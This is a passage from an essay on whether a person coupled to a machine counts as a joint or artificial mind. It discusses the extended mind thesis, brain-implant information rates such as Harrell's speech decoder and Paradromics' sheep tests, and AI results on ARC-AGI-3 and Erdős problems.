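A supporter of coupling can reply that the person and the machine are one mind, so it makes no sense to ask which of them did the work. The best-known argument for this is in "The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers.

*Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* recounts Clark and Chalmers's central example. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has an impaired memory, so he keeps important facts in a notebook. He reads in it that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there too. People would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

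Clark and Chalmers's reasoning rests on what later writers call the parity principle. According to *From computers to cultivation*, the principle holds that something outside the head counts as part of a piece of thinking for as long as it plays the same role in it as a process in the brain would. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, and the only obvious difference is that it is made of paper and kept in his pocket. They concluded that a person linked to an external object in this way can form "a cognitive system in its own right" (quoted in *Making AI Intelligible*, 2024).

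Erler and Müller list three conditions that Clark set out for a resource to count as part of a person's mind. The person must have it reliably available and normally use it, must accept what it provides more or less automatically, and must be able to get at the information easily. Otto's notebook meets all three, but not every library book does. An exocortex might meet them even better than the notebook, because Otto could not leave it behind.

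An AI often works very differently from a brain, so the parity principle may not fit it well. Some supporters of the extended mind therefore also use a complementarity principle, which allows an external resource to do something the brain does badly, as when a person multiplies large numbers on paper. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Clark and the philosopher Robert Wilson on "hybrid processes" whose inner and outer parts are very different but closely integrated.

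Clark applied the idea to generative AI in 2025. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind, and that people therefore need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits of checking what they let an AI do for them. The aim is for the thinking they hand over to improve their minds instead of weakening them.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the condition that the person accept the information automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that automatic acceptance is the main reason human-AI teams fail. A person who uses a language model well checks its answers, so the model is "consulted, not extended". If automatic acceptance is required, a language model can extend a person's mind only when that person uses it carelessly.

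Erler and Müller illustrate how strange this can become with Theodore, a man who follows the moral advice of an AI on his phone without hesitation every time. If the phone is part of his mind, Theodore reasons about ethics whenever the phone does, even though he may be unable to explain any of his decisions. They point out that this conclusion depends on the extended mind thesis, which is controversial.

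Supporters could relax the condition. People don't accept their own memories blindly either, and someone who vaguely remembers locking the door may go back to check. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold proposed the term "AI extenders" for AI systems closely coupled to a person's thinking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that they don't require automatic acceptance. Dropping that requirement allows for careful users, but makes it harder to distinguish an extender from a good adviser.

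### Being connected and being a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that being coupled to a mind doesn't make something part of it. A cyclist's heart speeds up and slows down with the bicycle's gears, but the gears are not part of the circulatory system. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes this criticism as the charge of a "coupling/constitution fallacy", an unjustified step from "the notebook affects Otto's thinking" to "the notebook is part of Otto's thinking".

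Clark could reply that the notebook's role matters more than its connection to Otto. *Embodying Bounded Rationality* calls this position "extended functionalism", the view that something is part of a cognitive system because of what it does there, regardless of where it is located. The gears are not part of the circulation because they don't pump blood, but most people would count a mechanical heart as part of it, even if the heart sat outside the body, because it does pump blood.

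This answers the charge of fallacy, but supporters still have to show that a particular device does the same job as part of a mind. Adams and Aizawa doubt that a notebook could, because they hold that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while ink marks get their meaning only from people's agreement. A defender could answer that a single nerve cell doesn't mean anything by itself either, yet it is part of a mind.

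A milder view, embedded cognition, holds that people depend heavily on their surroundings to think. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that this view denies only that the surroundings are literally part of the mind. Supporters of coupling need no stronger claim for most practical purposes, because an engineer can measure whether an implant helps someone solve problems without deciding where the person's mind stops.

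AI raises a difficulty that notebooks don't, because an AI might itself think. Itiel Dror and Stevan Harnad argued in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2008) that the cognitive technology people use does not become part of their mental states. The only technology they thought might really think was a robot that could pass the Turing test by being indistinguishable from a person. That robot would be a thinker in its own right, and its tools would be no more part of its mind than people's tools are part of theirs.

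If they are right, an AI good enough to do a person's thinking would be less like a notebook and more like a colleague. Even if the accountant worked with it all day and could finish its sentences, the two would remain separate.

### A joint mind need not be artificial

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it doesn't follow that a person with an AI is an artificial intelligence. With the notebook included, Otto still has a human mind, though part of its memory is on paper.

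In a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes, Clark wrote that "cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound", and he described the organism as the most active element for now. By that account, a successful exocortex would extend a human being, and even if Musk made AI a further layer of the self, that self would still be the person's.

*Extended Cognition and the Internet* also proposes the reverse arrangement, "human-extended machine cognition", in which people extend a machine. For example, a navigation service detects traffic jams using data from drivers' phones and selects which roads to recommend. The drivers act as its sensors, often without knowing it. Supporters of coupling might have a stronger case for calling this an artificial mind, but it would still rely on help from people.

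Zhang (2025), in *GPT is all you need*, would instead change the definition. Zhang proposes "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence in which human minds are "irreplaceable components", and regards it as a final design rather than a step toward autonomous AGI. Zhang calls much of the paper speculative.

Counting a person joined to a machine as AGI would cause confusion. People who ask when AGI will arrive often want to know when employers could do without them. Saying that it arrives when people and machines work well enough together doesn't answer that question, and a government that used this definition to plan for unemployment would be planning for the wrong thing.

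### Taking one part away

Removing each part is a practical way to find out what it contributes. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports that Hernández-Orallo and Vold define AI extenders similarly, as AI coupled so tightly to a person that the person would lose the added abilities if the AI were removed. Testing for human-level AI also requires removing the person, to see whether the machine can still do the range of mental work that people can do.

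If a system stops working when the person is removed, that does not by itself show that the person contributed to its thinking, since removing the power cable would also stop it. It helps to ask what could replace the person. A timer could replace someone who only pressed "continue" every hour. But if the only adequate replacement is another person, the system relied partly on human ability.

Testing a person without the machine can also give a misleading measure of what the machine adds. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) asks how to tell, when people perform worse after losing their AI, whether they have changed or are just missing something useful. An accountant who has relied on an AI for ten years may do worse without it than she did before she had it. Comparing her work with and without the AI would then exaggerate what it had added.

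Four cases show what the test can settle.

| Case | What remains without the person | What remains without the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A service secretly staffed by people | Software that passes messages along | People who can do the same work by post |
| A chess player with an engine | An engine that beats every human | An ordinary player with ordinary human abilities |
| An implant user who commands an AI agent by thought | An agent with all its abilities and no instructions | A person who has to do the task herself |
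| A brain replaced part by part | At first almost nothing, in the end everything | At first nearly a whole brain, in the end nothing |

**The staffed service.** A company advertises an AI that reads receipts, but clerks in a back office type in the figures. Customers who saw only the results could not tell that people were doing the work, and the service would pass any test of ability that a clerk would pass. All the definitions exclude this service, though *A Definition of AGI* does so only because it requires "an AI".

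In a more realistic case, software reads 950 of every 1,000 receipts correctly and clerks handle the 50 it can't read. The software does 95 per cent of the work, but it isn't at a clerk's level even at reading receipts, because a clerk can read all 1,000. But if the only help the software gets is from asking customers about receipts with the total torn off, it gets no more help than a clerk would need.

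Morris and colleagues class the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. Together, Stockfish and a human player can beat any unaided human at chess, and can also cook dinner, comfort a friend and learn Portuguese. All the generality comes from the player, because the engine can only play chess, yet the pair would count as a general intelligence with one superhuman skill if judged only by what it can do.

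*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes chess tournaments open to mixed teams of people and computers, which were won by the teams with the best methods of working together rather than by the strongest players or the strongest computers. That result would show synergy at chess, but it would not make the chess engine any more general.

A woman with a brain implant silently thinks "book me a train to Leeds on Friday", and an AI agent buys the ticket. The implant doesn't affect whether the agent counts as human-level AI, since she could have typed the same words. The agent's waiting for her command doesn't matter either, just as a travel agent who waits for customers still does the booking. If the agent could do the full range of human mental work once told what to do, it would be an AGI under the definition of Morris and colleagues, which depends on what a system can do, not on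 how people choose to deploy it.

The surveys' word "unaided" is less clear here, because choosing a goal might count as aid. It seems reasonable to allow the kind of short instruction an employee would get. If the woman had to correct the agent at every step, she would be doing part of the job.

Clark's conditions don't obviously make the agent part of her mind either. The implant gives her very easy access to it, but the conditions also require her to trust what it tells her more or less automatically, and she will probably check the date on the ticket before she pays.

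In the gradual replacement thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's brain a few cells at a time with artificial parts that do the same work. Early on, the result is plainly a person with an implant. Once the last cell has been replaced, the whole system is artificial and needs no human help, though people disagree about whether the original person has survived.

The removal test stops being useful halfway through the replacement. If the surgeons had replaced every second cell, neither the living cells nor the artificial ones could think without the others. This is the best example of a joint mind, and definitions that require "an AI" or "unaided machines" were not written to cover it.

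If the finished brain worked exactly as well as the original, and its owner was a well-educated adult, it would meet the standard of ability in *A Definition of AGI*. It would fail the surveys' definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Bostrom would probably not call it AI, because he lists copying a brain into a computer as a route to superintelligence separate from AI.

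## How much information can pass between a brain and a computer

A person and a machine would struggle to think as one without exchanging a lot of information. Musk's case for implants rests on the claim that today's links between people and computers carry too little. Published rates for implants range from one or two bits per second to more than 200, but much of that range comes from differences in how engineers count bits.

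### How to calculate an information rate

An information rate is the number of bits per second that a channel carries, after allowing for errors. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives Shannon's general formula:

R = [U(X) − U(X|Y)] / t

X is the message sent, Y is the message received, and t is the time in seconds. U(X) is the receiver's uncertainty about X before Y arrives, in bits, and U(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If someone chooses one of eight equally likely buttons, the receiver starts with three bits of uncertainty. A decoder that identifies the button conveys all three bits, while one that only narrows the choice to two buttons leaves one bit of uncertainty and so conveys two.

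Errors reduce the information a link carries more than proportionally. When Nicolelis's linked rats chose between two levers, a perfect link would have carried one bit per choice. At the decoder rat's best accuracy of about 70 per cent, the link carried about 0.12 bits per choice, because guessing would have been right half the time.

For people who move a cursor with an implant, engineers usually use a simpler formula. The user clicks on highlighted squares in a grid of N squares, and

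bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

The formula subtracts mistakes because each one is assumed to take one more selection to undo, and it uses N − 1 because one square is the delete key. Casey Harrell, the man with ALS whom Card and colleagues studied, reached 2.9 bits per second on a grid of 196 squares. Each correct selection is worth log₂(195), or 7.6 bits, so he made about one every 2.6 seconds after subtracting mistakes.

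For text, the rate in bits per second is words per minute multiplied by bits per word, divided by 60. The same speech can therefore give different rates, depending on how the bits are counted. Harrell's 56 words a minute come to 5.6 characters a second, counting five letters and a space to a word. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂(27), or 4.75 bits, and his rate would be about 27 bits per second. But English is very predictable. Someone who reads "thank you very mu", for example, can guess the next letters. Shannon estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about one bit, which makes Harrell's rate about 6 bits per second. Treating the 125,000 words in his decoder's vocabulary as equally likely gives about 17 bits per word, or 16 bits per second.

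### Why published rates differ

The task can affect the measured rate more than the device does. Card and colleagues also had Harrell select squares with an eye tracker, which needs no surgery. On the grid of 196 small squares, he reached 0.8 bits per second with his eyes and 2.9 with the implant. On a grid of 36 larger squares the order reversed, with 2.6 for his eyes and 1.7 for the implant, so a researcher could make either method look better by changing the size of the squares.

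Some researchers use a different measure, which Paul Fitts devised in the 1950s. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains, Fitts expressed the difficulty of reaching a target in bits, then divided it by the time the movement took. In his original formula, moving 16 centimetres to a target one centimetre wide counts as log₂(2 × 16 / 1), or 5 bits, however many other targets are on the screen. Using a measure of this kind, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) put an ordinary mouse at roughly 5 to 6 bits per second and a BCI without an implant at under 0.5. Neuralink puts mouse users at 8 to 10 bits per second. A claim that an implant beats a mouse therefore means little unless people used both on the same task.

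Accuracy figures have a similar problem. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), an earlier paper on Harrell, reported 99.6 per cent accuracy on his first day with a vocabulary of 50 words. The next day, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, accuracy was 90.2 per cent. Although accuracy fell, each correct word carried three times as much information, assuming the words in each vocabulary were equally likely.

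The *Publications timeline* from BrainGate, the group of universities that runs Harrell's trial, describes a 2017 result as typing at 39 correct characters a minute, "3.7 bits per second". At one bit per character, 39 characters a minute is 0.65 bits per second, so the two figures come from different ways of counting.

### The best results in people

Harrell's case is the longest and best documented of anyone using a speech implant at home. In just under two years after his surgery, he logged 3,801 hours on the system, including time when it was on but idle. He used it on 444 of 653 days and returned to full-time work. Without the implant, he could communicate at 6.8 words a minute through an expert interpreter or 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. The implant made him about eight times as fast.

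His 56 words a minute and his accuracy of over 99 per cent come from different conditions, though press reports often put them together. Card and colleagues measured the 99 per cent when he tried to say aloud sentences shown on a screen, at about 31 words a minute. He later found it less tiring to mouth words silently, which raised his speed to about 50 words a minute in the same kind of test, with 96.5 per cent of words correct.

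The 56 is his average in daily life, where he rated the sentences himself. The decoder got 53 per cent of them exactly right, he corrected another 13 per cent, and he marked 26 per cent as "mostly correct", by which he meant that at least about two-thirds of the words were right. The remaining 8 per cent were wrong. He judged strictly and often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect score less likely. However, these results come from only one man, and the system requires wires through his skull and a rack of computers that cannot leave the house.

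*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), published in March by BrainGate researchers, describes a different design. Two paralysed people tried to move their fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard, and a decoder identified the intended keys with help from a language model. The faster participant's best speed was 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak, while the other had ALS. Someone who can speak could dictate faster than this, so the result matters more for people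 like the participant with ALS, and as a step towards restoring hand movement.

Neuralink's figures come from the company, and independent researchers have yet to confirm them. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports the company's January figures: 21 participants worldwide, a cursor speed of over 10 bits per second for one of them in his first week, and typing at 40 words a minute by imagined finger movements. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) puts the number of participants at 26 by June, but Basenor is a retailer, so this is weak evidence. For speech, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*, a Russian news report, gives a rate of 75 words a minute with 5.8 per cent errors, from one participant's first week. If confirmed, that would beat Harrell's performance.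 The Neuralink participant belongs to a trial called VOICE, which FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists as an early feasibility study running until October 2028. The company doesn't have to report the trial's results until a year after that.

The last column below counts one bit per character. It assumes six characters per word, except for BrainGate, which published its own character count.

| Result | Words a minute | Errors | Bits per second |
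|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues, copying aloud | 31 | Under 1% of words | 3.1 |
| Card and colleagues, copying silently | 50 | 3.5% of words | 5.0 |
| Card and colleagues, daily life | 56 | 47% of sentences not right at first | 5.6 |
| BrainGate typing, faster of two people | 22 | 1.6% of words | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, company figure | 40 | Not stated | 4.0 |
| Neuralink speech, company figure, one person | 75 | 5.8% | 7.5 |

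### Two hundred bits per second, in sheep

Paradromics, a Texas company that makes a wireless implant, has published the highest rate. The company's *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds, and describes this as 10 to 20 times what BrainGate or Neuralink have shown in people.

The company's engineers played sequences of tones to sheep and recorded from the part of the brain that processes sound. Software then tried to identify each tone from the recording. The engineers calculated the rate with Shannon's formula, using the tones they had played as X and the software's guesses as Y. To demonstrate the system with text, they assigned each letter a five-tone sequence, played a passage to a sheep in these tones and decoded the letters from the brain recording. Using five tones per letter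 made the decoding more reliable but reduced the rate for text to well below 200.

This is a fair test of how much information the hardware can pick up, and it is stricter than many because it includes the delay. But the information came from a loudspeaker, and the sheep only had to hear it. BrainGate and Neuralink measured people who had to decide on each message they communicated. Their results also depend on how quickly a person can do that, so they are not directly comparable with the sheep result.

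### Whether people have more to send

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argued that people would have little use for a fast channel between brain and computer, because human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second whatever channel it uses. A skilled typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. Comfortable speech, at 160 words a minute, gives 13 bits per second.

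To test whether slow fingers and tongues limit the brain's output, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that involve little movement. In one, people study a Rubik's cube for a few seconds and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. A recent record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long looking as turning, which suggests that their hands are not what limits them. The best memoriser of playing cards learned the order of a shuffled pack in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising strings of ones and zeros is equivalent to 5 bits per second.

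By contrast, they estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more than comes out. They put the optic nerve at up to 100 million bits per second, well above Bostrom's figure for the retina. According to Scientific American, they call the feeling that one's mind is much faster than its output the "Musk illusion".

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average. Their table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, recognising objects at 30 to 50, and speech in 17 languages at 39. The gap between that 39 and the 13 for English narration probably comes more from how researchers estimate the predictability of language than from how people talk. A factor of four matters little to Zheng and Meister, who want to explain a factor of a hundred million, but it would matter a great deal to someone designing an implant. Even the top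 of their range, 50 bits per second, is only half of what Musk gave as the peak of human communication.

Zheng and Meister argue that the richness of a scene is largely an illusion, in reply to the common objection that a single glance at a garden seems to contain far more than 10 bits. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, but the rest seems sharp too because it becomes so whenever they look at it. Dinner guests who close their eyes and try to describe the table soon find out how little they took in. This is a problem for Musk's example of the bouquet, because someone asked how many petals each flower had might find that their mental picture held much less than it seemed to.

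People might also learn without noticing. When experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, the animals' visual cortex partly rewired to suit. But the rewiring took weeks or months, and narrowing the range of likely angles from 180 degrees to 40 provides only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information.

A harder objection is that nobody has measured the rate without a natural body and a fixed task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that there could be a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head and that only experiments can settle it, but doubts that it is faster by orders of magnitude. A person solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn, and leaves the details to practised movements, touch and the mechanics of the cube. Similarly, a speaker can say very little and mean a lot, because the listener shares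 the language and knows the context of the conversation. On this account, much of the detail in what people do and mean comes from these other sources, so their slow choices don't mean that the brain holds a much richer message that it can't get out.

Matt Angle of Paradromics raises a different objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A robot could throw the ball for a paralysed player who sent it "left" or "right", but the player would miss the fun. Zheng and Meister suggest that a machine could describe the scene in words to blind people, and that paralysed people who can talk could give spoken orders to an exoskeleton. Angle thinks such aids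 are useful but will not satisfy people who want to see their children's faces or move their own arms.

Jiang also points out that a device may have to record far more than it sends. A speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate, even though the number is only a few characters. Similarly, he argues, more electrodes can make a decoder more accurate and reliable even if its output stays at tens of bits per second.

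Angle concedes most of what Zheng and Meister say about output, even though his company sells implants with high data rates. He writes that if behaviour stays below 100 bits per second, a telephone modem from 1959 could carry everything a person with a whole-brain interface wanted to do. He wants more bandwidth for better decoding and richer experience, neither of which would make a healthy person think faster.

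A new kind of interface could still exceed ten bits per second. But Harrell already produces nearly half as many words per minute as a fast typist. A perfect implant might double his speed or a little more, which would help him a great deal, but someone who can already type and talk would gain far less.

### Writing to the brain

Engineers have got much less information into the brain than out of it. Angle describes current artificial vision as about a hundred tiny flashes of light, called phosphenes. If a device could switch each one on and off independently, an image would contain about 100 bits. By comparison, the screen of a 1989 Game Boy had 23,040 dots. Neuralink's Blindsight would also start at low resolution. Musk has compared its initial resolution to early Atari graphics, though he hopes the device will eventually surpass natural sight.

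Touch has given more practical results. Jiang cites a 2021 experiment in which electrodes in the brain produced feelings of touch that improved a person's control of a robotic arm. A few simple sensations can be very useful, because without them the person has to watch the robot's fingers to know whether they have closed on a cup.

Another approach uses living cells to make the connections. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons from a dish sit on the surface of the cortex and grow into it, while a light above them switches them on. In Neuralink's experiments, three of seven mice learned to respond to signals sent this way, after an average of 21 days of training. At Science Corporation, a rival that two of the patent's inventors founded, five of nine mice learned to report when the light had switched the cells on. Each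 report of whether the light was on carries at most one bit. The cells might make many more connections than wires do and cause less damage, but nobody has tried this in a person.

The memory implant that Bostrom described in rats also carried one bit, a choice between two levers. It raised performance above that of a normal rat, which makes it the closest thing to the enhancement that supporters of coupling hope for. Nobody has shown that an implant has raised the mental ability of a healthy person. The human trials have enrolled people who are paralysed or cannot speak, and have tried to restore abilities they lost. Harrell's implant did not improve his thinking, which was not impaired.

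Jiang also questions whether more stimulation could install a skill. Copying a pattern of activity from a pianist's cortex would not make someone else a pianist, because the pattern suits the pianist's own muscles, reach and habits of correction. The learner would still have to practise, although stimulation might speed that up. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write in facts or abstract ideas, which don't depend on a particular body. A person merging with an AI would want these most, but there is almost no evidence yet about whether an implant could provide them.

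### Who did the work

Harrell's rate of 27 bits per second includes the predictable part of English, which the rate of 6 leaves out. A good enough language model can supply that part, so his brain signals have to supply only the 6 bits per second. This is a large part of why speech decoders work as well as they do with so few electrodes.

It also means that a decoder's mistakes can look like sentences. One decoded sentence that Harrell marked as mostly correct read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A listener can't tell which words came from Harrell and which from the statistics of English. He remains the author because he sees the text, can correct it and says whether it is what he meant. Jiang argues that this confirmation turns a decoded brain state into something a person has said, since the brain also prepares words that the person is only reading, imagining or holding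 back. As decoders get faster, checking may take up more of the time.

An AI copilot goes further and helps to choose or carry out the action, usually by predicting what the user intends. This can make the standard formula misleading. Suppose a screen has eight buttons and the copilot can predict from context that the user will want "send" nine times out of ten. The formula still counts each correct selection as log₂(7), or 2.8 bits. But the user's signal only has to resolve the uncertainty left after the copilot's prediction, which is 0.75 bits if the other seven buttons are equally likely. The prediction accounts for the rest. Researchers could measure the copilot's contribution by replacing the user's signals with random ones and seeing how often the system still pressed the right button.

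Zheng and Meister welcome this sort of help because a robot that predicts what its user wants needs only a few words of instruction. Angle accepts it as a stopgap but thinks it makes people lose the sense of acting for themselves. That loss depends on what the machine takes over. In the trial by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the man who regained his grip still chose when to grasp, while an AI system adjusted the force, much as reflexes do in healthy people.

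Neuralink showed a much larger handover on 29 October 2026. Its engineers had built eight prototypes during 72 hours at the home of a VOICE participant with ALS, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. One detects when he is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button to start and stop the decoder. Another puts his synthetic voice straight into a phone call, and he used it to ring his wife. In a third, he thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's xAI, takes control of the computer and does it. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that only this participant has tried the prototypes and that Neuralink has published no detailed data on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

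The agent gets more done for the user without increasing the bandwidth between brain and computer, although NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026) reports that Neuralink presented it as an illustration of how to increase that bandwidth. "Book me a train to Leeds on Friday" is eight words, or about 48 bits at one bit per character. If buying the ticket by hand takes 100 clicks, and each click carries as much information as one on Harrell's grid of small squares, the user would have to send 760 bits, about 16 times as many. The agent supplies the difference, partly from information about how booking sites work and partly by making choices the user didn't specify, such as which morning train to take. Harrell's implant could send the eight words in about nine seconds, while someone who can talk could say them in three.

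## What digital systems have done, and the claimed limit

A good way to test whether digital hardware has a limit is to look at tasks that someone said in advance machines could not do. Buying a train ticket is a weaker test because nobody claimed that machines would never manage it. People who believe in a limit have mostly argued from principle, without naming tasks or dates, but a few of their statements are definite enough to check.

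### Predictions definite enough to check

In his 2015 interview with Miles, Nicolelis said that "a computer will never produce intuition". His example was mathematics, where he believed Gödel had shown that mathematicians need intuition as well as numbers. Nobody can observe intuition directly, but it presumably matters most when a mathematician picks a promising approach to an unsolved problem. If Nicolelis was right, computers should fail at such problems.

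Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman concluded in 2022 that no algorithm could discover truly new uses for things. That suggests a program would do badly in unfamiliar surroundings where nobody had told it what anything was for.

A third prediction came from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and has no theory about hardware. It expected that even an AI that solved its newest puzzles would need many more attempts than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the results of testing this prediction.

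### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish in full.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same set with a different harness (the software that connects a model to a game). In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, so Astra is in much the same position as Otto, who has to look everything up in his notebook. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories.

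| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had used the standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent in that harness.

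The higher score is, however, good evidence in the argument about digital hardware, because both harnesses are digital and neither includes a person. Someone who thinks that no digital machine could learn these games has to explain the best result a digital machine has achieved, whichever part of the software was responsible for it.

ARC Prize's prediction about attempts also failed. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. This is a fairly demanding standard because it excludes everyone who gave up. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

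Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. For a game with mechanisms that extend, retract and rotate, it invented a kind of algebraic shorthand to record their lengths and plan its moves. In another setup, where it could write and run programs, it wrote one to navigate a maze, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols.

This is evidence against Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman if learning by experiment what an unfamiliar object does counts as discovering a new use for it. They could fairly reply that the games' designers had already decided everything each object could do, whereas nobody decided in advance that a dictionary could prop open a door. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are closed-ended, with fixed rules and goals, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. The result therefore refutes the prediction in its simple form, but does not settle whether a machine would notice uses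 that no designer had planned.

### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid part of this difficulty, because nobody has settled the answer yet. They are also harder to do well on from memory. If a problem has already been solved, a model trained on most of the published literature may be able to repeat a proof it could never have found.

The FrontierMath Tier 4 test comes close to this standard. It consists of research-level problems whose setters already know the answers. When the research institute Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent for Astra, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

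Epoch AI now also uses problems that were open when it chose them. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public list of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) includes 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve publication in a high-level journal.

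Each AI system gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers but has no internet access. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Astra scored 3 per cent, or two of the 68 conjectures.

That low score measured one model on a $300 budget and did not show a ceiling. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single release by OpenAI, which had used a newer model and was not bound by the $300 budget.

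It is still worth checking whether a problem was really open. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found solutions in published papers that Bloom had not known about, which is useful to a mathematician but is not evidence of intuition. Epoch AI's results are less likely to have this problem, because all the known solutions to its problems date from after June 2026, and none of the models it has tested has training data from after that month.

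### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model, including solutions to many Erdős problems, in 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims full solutions to roughly 6 per cent of them.

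People seem to have contributed little to the mathematical arguments. *OpenAI Just Posted Hundreds More Results On Major Math Problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. However, Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the other prompts contained.

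OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had ruined the argument in one and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal for mathematics at the frontier.

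About 42 per cent of the main results come with a complete Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, is more worried about the rest. He expects most to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Those failures would be especially useful to anyone looking for a ceiling, because a real ceiling should appear as a kind of problem that models keep failing at however much computing power they have.

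### What a computer-checked proof establishes

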